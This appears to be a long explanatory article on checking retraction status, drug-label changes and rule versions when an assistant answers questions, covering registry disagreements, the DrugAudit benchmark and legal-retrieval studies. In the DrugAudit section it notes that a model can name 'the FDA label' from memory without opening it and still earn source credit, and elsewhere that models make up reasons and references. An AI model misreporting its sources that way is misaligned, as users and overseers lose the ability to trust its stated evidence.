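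Checking a claim after the answer has gone out delays nobody, but the user may already have acted on the advice. Only a later check, though, can catch changes made after the answer. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,330 retracted clinical trials. The median time from publication to retraction was 21 months. They found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from these trials. In 38 percent of the reviews, at least one of the retractions came before the review did, so a last check before publication could have caught it. The other 62 percent came out before any of their trials had been retracted. To catch cases like these, an assistant would have to record which sources went into each answer, check them again later and contact the user. Most people would welcome that follow-up about a dosing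 answer but find it odd after a casual question.

### From a sentence to a record

To match a claim to its record, software has to find the source behind the claim, find an identifier for that source, and use the identifier to look up the registry entry, and each of these steps can fail.

Many claims in an answer have no citation, so the assistant has to search for a source, and the paper it finds may not be the one the model learned the claim from. A search for a distinctive claim, such as a loss of 6 to 8 kilograms in 12 weeks, may lead straight to the trial, but a general claim such as "vinegar helps with weight loss" could come from dozens of papers. If several independent trials support a claim, the retraction of one may hardly matter, so the assistant should also note how much the claim depends on each source. If it can't find a source, it shouldn't imply that it has checked the claim's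 status.

When an answer does include a reference, the reference may be wrong or invented. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes software that uses a language model to split the reference into title, authors, journal and year. The software then searches Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million papers, for the closest matches and scores how well each field agrees. Even for an invented reference, the closest match is a real paper, and if the software accepts it too readily, it will report the status of a paper the answer didn't cite.

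Existing tools for spotting bad references raise many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such tools on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which were invented or otherwise faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
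| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged half of the good ones. Common causes of error included garbled text from PDFs and gaps in the databases. *Testing Our Foundations*, a 2026 study of references in computing education, treats failed matches more cautiously. Of 904 references that an earlier step had failed to link, 239 also had no title match in Semantic Scholar, but the study counts a reference as invented only if repeated manual searches found no such publication and some of its details were provably false. An assistant can seldom be that thorough, so "I couldn't find this paper" is usually the most it should say. Several failures in one list are more suspicious, since *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that parsing errors rarely cause consecutive mismatches in conference papers.

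### Missing codes and multiple names

A registry may lack an identifier for a real, correctly cited paper. Crossref explains that in the Retraction Watch data, the field for a missing DOI can be blank or contain the word "unavailable", capitalized or not. A missing PubMed ID can appear as 0. Software that treats these entries as real identifiers will match a paper without a DOI to every other record without one. It should treat them as missing and compare titles, authors, journals and years instead. The data also have separate fields for the paper's DOI and the retraction notice's DOI. If the software searches both without distinguishing them, an assistant could get a warning for correctly citing the notice.

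Drugs have the opposite problem of too many names. A British user may ask about paracetamol when the American label says acetaminophen, so the software needs a table of synonyms. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds one partly from RxNorm, a US catalogue of standard drug names. Finding the right ingredient may not be enough to answer a dosing question, because tablets, injections and combination products can have separate labels, and the maximum dose on one may be wrong for another.

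Papers can also exist in several versions, each with its own status. Avissar-Whiting (2022), in *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences*, looked for preprints whose later journal versions had been retracted. Of the 30 on three large preprint servers, only 11 carried a clear note of the retraction. These were the easy cases, because the servers had already linked each preprint to its journal version. Among preprints more than two years old, 45 percent on Research Square and about three-quarters on bioRxiv and medRxiv had such links. Some of the rest were never published in a journal, but others were published and not linked. The data are from 2021, and the servers may have improved since.

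If an assistant looks up only the preprint's DOI, it can miss a journal's retraction of the same research. Europe PMC, a free database of life-science papers, tries to link preprints to their journal versions. According to *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC*, the database compares titles and the first author's surname when a preprint server doesn't supply the journal article's DOI. Once it has linked one version of a preprint, it links the others too, which helps when the title changes between drafts.

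The assistant still has to say which version was retracted. Only 5 of the 30 preprints Avissar-Whiting studied had been withdrawn, and in at least one case an article was retracted because of an error the journal itself had made, and the journal published a replacement. When only the journal article has been retracted, the assistant can accurately say "The journal version of this study was retracted in May," but not "This preprint was retracted."

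### A review that rests on retracted trials

A source can be in good standing and still depend on work that isn't, as with the vinegar meta-analysis. Suppose a nurse asks whether granisetron prevents nausea after surgery better than droperidol. The assistant finds a 2006 systematic review by Carlisle and colleagues, one of several examples that Xu and colleagues reanalysed. The review pooled 19 trials and found that nausea was 36 percent more common with droperidol, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 77 percent. The assistant drafts an answer favouring granisetron.

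A lookup of the review itself finds no retraction. Xu and colleagues left retracted reviews out of their study. The assistant then needs the list of trials behind this particular result rather than the review's full reference list, because reviews also cite trials they excluded. It matches each of the 19 trials to the registry and finds that 16 have been retracted. In the remaining three, the estimated risk of nausea with droperidol is 0.94 times the risk with granisetron, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.33, so droperidol could be somewhat better or somewhat worse.

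The revised answer should say that granisetron's apparent advantage came from trials that journals later retracted, and that the three remaining trials don't show which drug works better. It shouldn't say that the drugs are equally good, because three trials with such a wide interval don't show that either.

The same review compared dizziness after droperidol and after a placebo. All eight trials in that comparison have been retracted, so no evidence is left for the result. In 2014 a guideline from the Society for Ambulatory Anesthesia drew on the review when it described the safety of anti-nausea drugs as "well established". An assistant that started from the guideline would have to go through the review to reach the trials, and checking the status of the guideline and the review would not reveal the need to do so.

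Recalculated meta-analyses give some indication of how often this extra work would change an answer. When Xu and colleagues recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without their retracted trials, the direction of the effect changed in 8.4 percent and statistical significance in 16.0 percent, while neither changed in about four-fifths. Earlier results varied more widely. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one study of 229 meta-analyses in which removing the retracted papers made no significant difference, and another in which removing them changed the results of more than half of 22.

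Checking for retracted trials is most useful in small meta-analyses, because their results are the most fragile. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, a meta-analysis of four trials found no clear difference between two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene, in how many mature follicles they produced. Removing the one retracted trial left a small but clear advantage for letrozole. The reason for a retraction also matters, because about 29 percent of the 1,330 trials were retracted for reasons other than problems with their data, and removing those trials automatically could discard sound evidence.

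Even with a local registry, much of the work is finding out which trials a review used. Some reviews list them only in supplementary files, and Xu and colleagues relied on 60 trained volunteers to extract the data. An assistant therefore can't be expected to recalculate the result for most answers. A more practical approach is to count the retracted trials, warn the user if they make up a large share of the trials in the review, and look for a newer review that leaves them out.

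Only 5 percent of systematic reviews affected by a retraction were later corrected, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, so an assistant often won't find an updated version. An update may also exclude trials that the registry doesn't list as retracted. *The Effects of Vitamin D Supplementation During Pregnancy*, which updated an earlier review, dropped two retracted trials and a third that had the same corresponding author but had not been retracted. The review discloses this choice, so readers can disagree with it. An assistant may report the exclusion as the reviewers' judgement, but it should still give the third trial's status as not retracted.

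## How complete and accurate retraction registries are

Retraction registries miss some retractions and wrongly mark some sound papers as retracted, so an assistant can find the right record and still get the wrong status. Many of these errors come from how retractions get into the registry.

### From the notice to the registry

A retraction notice is normally a separate document with its own DOI, and the publisher should tell Crossref which paper it retracts. Crossref's *Registering updates* explains that only the notice's deposit records this link. If a publisher posts a notice on its website but skips the deposit, software that queries Crossref won't find the retraction. Crossref acknowledges that its members never reported many of the retractions in the Retraction Watch database.

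Retraction Watch finds retractions itself, and its staff check each entry by hand. In 2025 Crossref merged these entries into its own query interface, the first time it had added a third party's data to its records. Each retraction now has a "source" field set to either "publisher" or "retraction-watch". A retraction reported by both can appear twice, so a program that counts entries will overcount. The field is worth keeping because a retraction that only the publisher reported may be missing from Retraction Watch's own file, and so from any tool that relies on that file.

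### How far the indexes agree

Researchers at the University of Illinois have compared the main retraction indexes several times. In *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources*, Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) listed every publication with a DOI that was marked as retracted in at least one of four sources: Crossref, Retraction Watch, and two large subscription indexes, Scopus and Web of Science. Of the 49,924 publications listed, only 1,593 (3 percent) were marked as retracted in all four.

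That figure makes the indexes look worse than they are, because an index can't mark a paper it doesn't carry. Schneider and colleagues therefore also counted real disagreements, where one source marked an item as retracted and another carried the item without a mark. There were 10,512 of these, or 21 percent. The remaining 76 percent fall between the two figures: at least one source didn't carry the item, but the sources that did carry it agreed. (Another version of the abstract puts disagreement at almost 30 percent, but the group's follow-up, Salami, McCumber and Schneider (2024), in *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*, cites "over 1 in 5".)

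The 21 percent in disagreement matters more for status checks, because an assistant may get a normal-looking record for a retracted paper. If an index doesn't contain the paper, the assistant gets no record and can tell that the lookup failed. Scopus had no retraction mark on 32 percent of the listed items it carried, Crossref on 7 percent and Web of Science on 4 percent. The study gives no such figure for Retraction Watch, presumably because that database contains only papers with notices. A paper's absence from it could mean that the paper is sound or that Retraction Watch missed the retraction.

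These percentages probably overstate the misses. When the team examined 201 items by hand, only 115 were retracted papers. Another 59 were retraction notices, which some sources had evidently confused with the papers they retract, and 27 were neither. An index is correct to leave a retraction notice unmarked, but the comparison counts this as a miss.

The group later extended the comparison to 11 sources, including PubMed and several specialist databases. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* reports a combined list of 85,392 items and low agreement between sources, even when each source is assessed only on the items it covers. A separate study of public health, summarised by Library Learning Space (2024), found that databases such as PubMed, Web of Science and Scopus consistently marked fewer than half of 441 retractions.

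Retraction marks can also disappear. *Dataset tracking DOIs marked as retracted in Crossref as of April 2023* (Salami, 2025) lists 208 items that had lost their retracted mark by July 2024, although the items were still in Crossref. The publisher may have fixed a mistake, reinstated the paper, or accidentally overwritten a correct record. Salami's team had to check the publishers' websites to find each item's status. A developer with a local copy should therefore make sure each refresh removes marks that Crossref has dropped as well as adding new ones, and should log the removals.

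A more recent test, in October 2026, had better results. Gracia drew 400 papers at random from those retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, the catalogue that Elicit uses for filtering, had 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted. But Gracia took the sample from the Retraction Watch database, which also supplies data to OpenAlex. The test therefore shows that OpenAlex copies old entries well, but it can't reveal retractions missing from both.

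### Missing marks

Zotero, a free reference manager, warns users when they save a paper that Retraction Watch lists as retracted. In *Retracted articles* (2026), a thread on Zotero's forum, a user reports that Zotero still displayed a retracted Elsevier article as normal at the end of March 2026. Elsevier had marked the article as retracted at Crossref on 1 December 2025, and the publisher's page also showed the retraction. The user suspects that Zotero checks only the Retraction Watch data and that publishers' deposits at Crossref don't automatically reach that database. If so, an assistant using a local copy of the Retraction Watch file would have missed the retraction for four months, while one querying Crossref would have found it.

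Crossref's metadata can also lack retractions that Retraction Watch has recorded. A thread on Crossref's forum, active in November 2026, concerns one such case.

Sometimes Crossref and the Retraction Watch database both miss retractions. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who looks for errors in the scientific record, reported such a case in *Retracted articles not followed by a Crossref record update* (2026). The publisher Inderscience had put "RETRACTED ARTICLE" in front of titles on its own site but apparently hadn't updated Crossref, and the Retraction Watch database listed no retractions for Inderscience. Only the publisher's site would have revealed them. Cabanac found the same problem with Crossref records at World Scientific Publishing, which updated them after Crossref passed on the report.

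Other gaps arise before a publisher issues any public notice. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) covers the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computing research. The ACM's digital library dates from 1997, but its first listed retraction is from 2020, and 98 percent of its 354 retractions relate to one incident. The ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". It also keeps removed works in a private archive, so some removals may never reach a public registry.

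### Mistaken marks

Cabanac, posting as gcabanac, also reported 18 Elsevier articles that were marked as retracted in Crossref's data but not on Elsevier's website. Crossref replied that it doesn't edit what publishers deposit, and asked Elsevier to correct either the data or the website. Six months later nothing had changed, and Elsevier said it was investigating. Either the data or the website may be wrong. Until Elsevier says which, an assistant can only report that the two conflict.

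In a similar case, Elsevier had added "WITHDRAWN" to the titles of five papers in *Cardiovascular Research*. Their DOIs date from 2007, shortly before the journal moved to Oxford University Press, which left the titles unchanged. After Cabanac pointed out the conflict, Oxford University Press confirmed that nobody had withdrawn the papers and corrected the records.

Retraction Watch's hand-checking doesn't prevent every error either. In 2016 a journal accidentally republished a 2013 paper on mapping biogeographic regions, then retracted the duplicate. According to *Correcting a Retractiona Watch error*, a Zotero forum thread from 2026, the Retraction Watch file listed the original paper's DOI as retracted, so Zotero put a red warning on a sound paper. Zotero's developers told the user to contact Retraction Watch, the source of the error.

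A record can also give the right status but the wrong date. Elsevier gave Crossref the publication date as the date of the update for a paper that was published in April 2024 and retracted in February 2026. Elsevier confirmed the error to Crossref after Cabanac reported it in *Different semantics for updated date between 2 major publishers* (2026). An assistant reading that record would tell the user that the journal retracted the paper on the day it was published. It might also blame authors who cited the paper in 2025, before the retraction.

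### Kinds of notice and the reasons for them

Of 49,268 entries for ten publishers in the Retraction Watch database, Oppenlaender found that 93.5 percent were retractions, 4.7 percent expressions of concern, 1.6 percent corrections and 0.2 percent reinstatements. These shares don't show how often journals issue each kind of notice, because the database collects corrections and expressions of concern less thoroughly than retractions.

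Publishers also use the notices differently. Expressions of concern make up 27 percent of the entries for SAGE, while IEEE, an engineering society, has only one among its more than 10,000 entries. A SAGE paper under investigation may therefore carry a warning long before any retraction, but a doubtful IEEE paper will probably have no mark until it is retracted. Elsevier accounts for 86 of the 98 reinstatements.

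An entry can list several of the database's 111 reasons for retraction. After grouping similar ones, Oppenlaender found that 39 percent of retractions cited problems with results or conclusions, 36 percent the involvement of a third party, 31 percent plagiarism, 26 percent concerns about data and 23 percent concerns about peer review. These shares depend heavily on how the reasons are grouped and which papers are included. Gracia put plagiarism at 11 percent among retracted papers in a set of AI training data. Oppenlaender's plagiarism category is broader, since it includes copyright claims and material taken from dissertations.

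The reason affects what an assistant should do with the paper. The table below gives some of the reasons defined in Retraction Watch's user guide, with a suggested response to each when it is the only reason listed.

| Reason | What happened | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Results Not Reproducible | Repeating the experiment failed to replicate the results | Stop relying on the finding |
| Duplication of Content through Error by Journal/Publisher | The journal published the same content twice by mistake | Cite the copy that still stands |
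| Retract and Replace | The journal is replacing the paper with a new version | Use the new version |
| Withdrawn as Out of Date | The journal retired an old review or guideline | Look for a current one |
| Nonpayment of Fees and/or Refusal to Pay | Someone didn't pay for services, licences or access | Report the retraction, but don't treat it as evidence against the finding |
| Notice – Limited or No Information | The notice barely explains itself | Don't rely on the paper, and tell the user that the reason is unknown |

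The tag in the last row is common. Oppenlaender found it on 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions. Those 9,526 alone make up a fifth of all retractions from the ten publishers, so for many papers an assistant can report a retraction but can't explain it. It shouldn't guess, since models often make up a reason when asked for one.

The word "withdrawn" needs similar care. Under Elsevier's *Article withdrawal* policy, the publisher can withdraw an article that it posted too early or twice through its own error. Reading "withdrawn" as an accusation of fraud would be unfair to authors in these cases.

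### Were the Implanon papers retracted?

Registries can also disagree because people dispute what counts as a retraction. In 1998 and 1999 the journal *Contraception* published eight papers on Implanon, a contraceptive implant, with some of the data coming from clinics in Jakarta. In 2004 the journal printed a letter about an audit there that had found incorrect data on patients' report forms. The investigators and the manufacturer, Organon, had concluded that the results weren't valid and that the papers should be retracted. PubMed marked all eight as retracted, but the journal's website showed no change for two decades.

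*When PubMed got it right, Elsevier got it wrong* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the site's research director, Alison Abritis, noticed the conflict and wrote to the journal in 2024. Elsevier, the publisher, replied that PubMed had "wrongly picked up" the letter as a retraction notice. It also admitted that the journal had delayed the retractions, which finally appeared on 30 May 2025. Retraction Watch sides with PubMed and suspects that the journal itself marked the papers as retracted when it sent the letter's details to PubMed.

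Elsevier has a point about the formal status, since a letter calling for a retraction isn't a retraction. But PubMed's mark was far more useful to readers. Other publications cited the eight papers 329 times from 2005 onward, after the people responsible for the studies had disowned the results. A yes-or-no field can't record both that the journal had issued no retraction notice and that the investigators had said the results were invalid, but an assistant asked about Implanon in 2015 should have reported both.

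More often, the retraction is clear but people dispute whether it was justified. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) mentions a lawsuit over the retraction of papers on abortion pills, with an arbitration decision expected in September. The database can list an author's objection among the reasons for a retraction, so an assistant can mention the dispute without taking a side.

### What the NISO practice changes

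The recommended practice that NISO approved in June 2024 addresses several of these faults. It standardises the information journals pass on once they have decided to retract a paper, and so targets the steps between the retraction notice and the registry. It doesn't cover when journals should retract.

The problems the practice identifies include publishers using one DOI for both the paper and the notice, and publishers deleting a record instead of updating it. It defines 23 pieces of metadata for the retracted paper and 20 for the notice, and eight in each set are essential. Publishers should link the paper and the notice in both directions, make the notice free to read, print the retraction date on the paper's first page, and send the change to databases in a form that software can process. Inderscience would have avoided the problem Cabanac reported if it had followed the last step.

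The practice recommends that publishers give the reason for a retraction but doesn't require it, partly because they may need an institution's consent before they mention misconduct. It doesn't cover corrections. When a paper has an expression of concern, publishers don't normally change its title, so a program that searches titles for "RETRACTED:" will miss these papers. NISO encourages publishers to update older retractions "when possible", but the practice is voluntary. The missing and mistaken marks that Cabanac reported were still there in 2026, two years after the practice was approved. Some date from long before the practice, so they show slow adoption rather than a flaw in its design.

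### Does combining registries help?

Since each registry has gaps, the obvious remedy is to query several and treat a paper as retracted if any of them lists it as retracted. In a small test reported in *Assessing database accuracy for article retractions*, Sebo and Sebo (2025) searched three databases for retracted articles from 20 medical journals and found 35 in total. Retraction Watch had 32 of them, Web of Science 26 and PubMed 25.

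The misses were clustered by journal. All three retractions that Retraction Watch lacked came from *Archives of Medical Science*. Seven of the ten that PubMed lacked came from the *European Journal of Internal Medicine* and had the same author. A registry that is nearly complete overall can therefore be almost useless for a particular journal, and a second registry helps most for such journals. The total of 35 is a minimum, because it excludes any retraction that all three databases missed.

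Retraction Watch listed the most retractions, but Sebo and Sebo found mistakes in its entries for 16 of the 35 articles, compared with one for Web of Science and none for PubMed. Most of the mistakes were in the publication year, article type or authors' names, while the retraction years and reasons were all correct. Such mistakes would rarely change the reported status, but they could stop software from matching a paper that has no DOI.

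A larger comparison also favours combining sources. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós searched seven databases in a 2024 study whose abstract appears in NISO's *Indexing Retracted Literature*. OpenAlex, Web of Science and a free index called Scilit together covered 99 percent of the retracted publications, notices and withdrawals in the sample. But coverage doesn't measure how many of the retraction marks are right, and combining sources brings in all their mistakes.

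When OpenAlex added the Retraction Watch data in December 2023, it put every kind of notice into one yes-or-no field called "is_retracted". This marked about 2,300 works as retracted that had only received corrections or expressions of concern, according to OpenAlex's notice to users (Portenoy, 2024, *Retractions data update*). Hauschke and Nazarovets (2025) found that the source metadata had been accurate, so the errors came only from combining the notices in one field. OpenAlex fixed the errors in March 2024, but anyone still using its January or February 2024 files has them.

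Suppose 20 of 10,000 papers have been retracted, and a registry lists 18 of them and wrongly lists 2 sound papers. Adding a second registry of the same quality, with unrelated errors, would cut the expected misses from 2 to 0.2 and raise the false listings from 2 to about 4. If the second registry were a copy of the first, nothing would change. Real registries fall between these two cases. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, has used Retraction Watch data since 2022, and Crossref and OpenAlex now include it too. Four matching listings may therefore come from one entry, as with the biogeography paper, and shouldn't count as four confirmations.

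Requiring all the registries to agree would be much worse, since only 3 percent of the listed items in the 2023 comparison would have met that requirement. A combined list is better used to decide which papers need a closer look. If a paper is marked in any registry, the assistant should check the publisher's notice to confirm that it concerns this paper, that it is a retraction rather than a correction, and when it took effect. Few papers are marked, so this adds little work, and Oppenlaender found only 2.4 percent of retractions behind a paywall. If the publisher's page and the registry conflict, as they do for the 18 Elsevier articles, the assistant should tell the user what each shows.

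## Which source to trust for drug warnings and changing rules

The journal's notice settles a paper's status, even if retraction indexes disagree. Drug warnings and legal rules are harder, because several official texts can be correct at once. Each manufacturer's version of a drug has its own label, each country has its own regulator, and a legislature can change one clause of a rule months before the change takes effect. If an assistant finds two official texts that contradict each other, it has to work out which one applies to the person asking.

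### Sources for drug warnings

*FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes FDA labels as the legally authoritative documents on prescription drugs in the United States. An assistant can find a label's text, or news about the label, through several official channels.

| Source | What it holds | How often it changes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyMed | The current label of each product, as the manufacturer submitted it | Daily | One drug can have dozens of entries |
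| openFDA | The same labels, split into fields that software can query | Weekly | Can be several days behind DailyMed |
| FDA safety communications | Announcements of new risks and label changes | When there is something to announce | Old announcements stay online after the advice changes |
| European Medicines Agency | Product information for drugs with EU-wide approval, and advice from a safety committee | The committee meets monthly | National agencies hold the information on many older drugs |
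| MHRA, the UK regulator | Leaflets, prescribing information and safety bulletins | Bulletins appear roughly monthly | Applies only in the UK |

openFDA's terms tell users not to rely on it for decisions about medical care and to assume that its results are unvalidated. An assistant can still use it to find out which label changed, as long as it then opens the label on DailyMed and gives the user that link.

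General web pages are a poor substitute because they leave out many of the dangers of drugs. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, checked which facts about 574 drugs appear in different kinds of text. Wikipedia named 20 percent of the conditions that the drugs treat, but only 10 percent of the contraindications (conditions that make a drug dangerous to take). FDA labels covered both about equally. When the team had models consult the labels for safety questions, accuracy rose by 15.8 percentage points in cases where the label stated the fact. They found labels for only 472 of the drugs, so nearly a fifth would have needed another source. Wikipedia is also slow to change. Rayeed and colleagues cite a 2014 audit in which more than a third of drug articles still lacked an FDA safety warning a year after it came out.

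A model can have the right label and still give the wrong answer. Xiong and colleagues asked ten models factual questions about 700 labels. The models averaged 22 percent without the label, 53 percent with the whole label and 79 percent with only the passages that contained the answer. The newest model they tested was GPT-5.2, and current models may read long labels better. Even so, it makes sense to give the model only the relevant section, and openFDA's separate fields make that easy.

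### A warning that left the box

In 2003, the FDA began approving new labels for the whole class of menopause hormone drugs after the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, found serious risks. The new labels eventually included a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label, about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. In November 2025, the agency asked manufacturers to remove those statements from the box.

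News reports came out before the labels changed. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) appeared on the day of the announcement. The first label changes were approved three months later, according to Eglovitch's *FDA approves labeling changes for six menopausal hormone therapy products* (2026). Approvals for three more products, all patches containing the hormone estradiol, followed in October, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026).

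| Date | What the FDA did | What a check on one brand of estradiol patch should report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2025 | Asked companies to remove the statements | Still in the box, removal requested |
| 12 February 2026 | Approved new labels for six products | Removed if the brand is one of the six, otherwise still in the box |
| 30 October 2026 | Approved new labels for three more patches | Removed if the brand is one of the nine, otherwise still in the box |

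By the end of October, 29 companies had proposed new labels and the FDA was still reviewing the rest. A model would report the warning as in place for every user if it relied on training data that ended in mid-2025, or as gone for every user if it relied on the headlines. To answer correctly, the assistant has to ask which product the user takes, not just which hormone.

Warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer still appear in the three patches' labels, outside the boxed warning. The Medical Letter, an independent drug bulletin, notes that estrogen-only products that act on the whole body keep a boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining. Estradiol patches are such products, so software that checks only whether a patch's label has a boxed warning would find one both before and after the change, and miss the change. It needs to compare the text of the box with the previous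 version.

An American label change does not alter the advice in other countries. In August 2019 the MHRA told British prescribers to use hormone therapy at the lowest dose and for the shortest time. The new American labels drop a very similar recommendation. An assistant that gives a British user the American text, or the reverse, may quote an official source accurately and still give the wrong country's advice. When the user's location is unclear, the assistant should ask, or at least name the regulator it is quoting.

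### What DrugClaw does with official sources

Wang and colleagues' system, DrugClaw, searches a fixed list of 57 active drug data sources, including openFDA's labels, the FDA's Orange Book of approved drugs and FAERS, the agency's collection of reported side effects. Each statement in an answer should link to the record behind it.

Matching names correctly matters as much as choosing good sources. One test question was how many FAERS reports of nausea mention atenolol, a heart drug. The correct number was 7,618, and DrugClaw answered 7,619 because the database had changed slightly during the day. Two other research systems, Biomni and DeepEvidence, queried the same official data without converting the drug's name to the form FAERS requires. Biomni found no reports, and DeepEvidence returned about 5 million, the total for all drugs.

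Wang and colleagues wrote DrugAudit, a set of 3,772 questions, to compare systems. Part of the scoring rewards citations to sources closer to the original record. Official records and research databases such as FDA labels, FAERS and PubMed have a weight of 1.0, curated databases such as DrugBank 0.7, and aggregators such as DrugCentral 0.5. An answer that cites an FDA label and DrugCentral scores 0.75, the average of the two weights. Citations to unrecognised sources are ignored, so adding a link to a blog would leave the score at 0.75.

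| System | Average source weight | Correctness of answers | Overall index | Overall index, unreadable verdicts counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugClaw, thorough mode | 0.918 | 0.685 | 0.632 | 0.504 |
| DrugClaw, fast mode | 0.916 | 0.656 | 0.626 | 0.548 |
| GPT-5, no lookup | 0.714 | 0.401 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| Biomni | 0.793 | 0.356 | 0.489 | 0.489 |
| DeepEvidence | 0.603 | 0.461 | 0.477 | 0.477 |
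| GPT-5-mini, no lookup | 0.817 | 0.268 | 0.430 | 0.430 |

The last column matters because a language model graded the answers, and the scoring software couldn't read its verdicts on nearly half of the thorough mode's answers. The headline correctness scores exclude those answers. If they are counted as wrong, the fast mode still scores highest, but the thorough mode scores just below GPT-5 working from memory.

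The test also favored DrugClaw, because Wang and colleagues queried the databases through DrugClaw's own connections and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to turn each record into a question. The results therefore show that DrugClaw is good at finding records in databases it was built to search. They are weaker evidence of how well it answers questions from patients, which aren't written from database records.

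The fast mode's refusals also appear less accurate than reported. The paper reports that when the fast mode declined to answer, the database had no data 91 percent of the time, but that figure again leaves out unreadable verdicts. The fast mode declined about 1,550 questions, and DrugAudit contains only 917 whose correct answer is "no data", so it must have declined at least 600 questions that had an answer.

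GPT-5-mini's source score is the oddest number in the table because it is higher than Biomni's, even though GPT-5-mini looked nothing up and Biomni queried real databases. A model can name "the FDA label" from memory without having opened it, and the weights don't distinguish this from an actual lookup.

Wang and colleagues' clozapine example compares answers with and without a lookup when nothing has changed. The question was whether the label of clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, has a boxed warning about agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. DrugClaw and GPT-5-mini both said yes, but only DrugClaw gave a citation, to the boxed-warning section. The citation is useful because it lets a doctor verify the answer quickly, but a patient would have received the same advice from either system. On yes-or-no questions in general, GPT-5 scored 0.505 from memory, and DrugClaw's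 fast mode scored 0.394.

DrugAudit tests whether a system finds and cites good sources, but not whether it notices a change, because each answer comes from one snapshot of a database. The source weights also don't account for dates, and a retracted paper in PubMed would earn the full 1.0. A test of change could use a different fact about clozapine. In 2025 the FDA ended a programme that required pharmacies to confirm patients' blood-test results before dispensing the drug, but kept the boxed warning. A model relying on memory could easily give the warning correctly but list the programme as still required.

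### Which version of a rule applies

Unlike a retracted paper, a repealed rule can still be the right answer. Someone correcting a 2023 tax return needs the rules for 2023, even if parliament has since replaced them. A lookup that returns only "repealed" would steer the user away from the correct text.

A law may enter into force on one date and start to apply on another. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, entered into force in May 2016, but companies didn't have to comply until 25 May 2018. An assistant that read "in force" in 2017 and told a company it was already breaking the law would have been wrong. The assistant also needs to know the date of the user's own situation, and often has to ask for it.

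Models handle these dates badly, and in 2026 several teams tested ways to help them. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, studied French tax law, which parliament amends every year. Retrieval from a collection of current texts returns the wrong version when the question concerns an earlier year. They address this by storing every version with its dates and searching only the versions that applied on the date in question. They chose questions whose correct answer differs from current law, so their results overstate how often the problem comes up in ordinary use.

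In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 312 questions on German statutes and tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on them. Without outside documents, the models did very poorly on amendments made after their training. Web search didn't reliably help, and on questions about past events it pulled the models towards the newer law. The team's two date-filtered methods did much better. Both extract the date of the facts from the question, then remove versions of the statute that didn't apply then.

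A model can know both versions of a law and still apply the wrong one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested models on China's Civil Code, which replaced several older statutes in 2021. Their main error was to apply the new code to cases that the old law governed. Two short quizzes in the study suggest that the models mostly knew which provisions belonged to which law, and knew the rules for choosing between them. They seem to have trouble applying those rules to the dates in a particular case. Ordinary software can compare two dates without error, so it makes sense to use it for that step.

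### Partial amendments and overruled cases

Amendments often change one clause and leave the rest of a document alone, and a registry that gives each document a single status is then misleading whichever status it shows. Recording changes clause by clause is more accurate but much harder. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tried this with rules on rooftop solar panels in India, in addition to the main experiment on replaced internet standards in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*. No official consolidated record existed, so they had an AI system read 111 documents from eight jurisdictions and list which clauses changed which. It listed 186 supposed changes. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 34 and judged that 5 weren't changes at all. The list also lacked 3 of the 14 replaced clauses that the test depended on.

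Having a model merge the amendments into an updated text is no safer. Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models produced exactly the right wording for 50 percent of single amendments and 21 percent of chains of several amendments. An assistant should read and search the official consolidated version where there is one. However, the EU's consolidated texts have no legal force, and the Official Journal prevails if they differ. When a decision depends on exact wording, the assistant should check the original act and its amendments.

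In countries where court decisions create binding law, later courts can overrule earlier cases. Lawyers check for this mainly with Shepard's (from LexisNexis) and KeyCite (from Westlaw), which list the later decisions that cite a case and flag the ones that criticise, limit or overrule it. Both require a subscription, so a general assistant may find a judgment on a free website without seeing any warning that it is out of date.

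An assistant still needs to read why a case was flagged. The flag may concern only one of several points the case decided, or it may come from a ruling in another state, whose courts can't overturn the first state's law. Later decisions can also remain valid after the case they relied on is overruled. In 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court added that it was not calling into question earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*. A meta-analysis, by contrast, loses support when its trials are retracted, so an assistant can't apply a rule for papers to case law.

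### When the sources disagree

Many apparent conflicts disappear once the assistant compares exactly what each text covers. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Check that the texts concern the same product or clause, the same country and the same date. An American label and a British leaflet can differ and both be current.
2. Find the document that made the change, such as the approved label or the amending act. Treat news reports, press releases and summaries as pointers to it.
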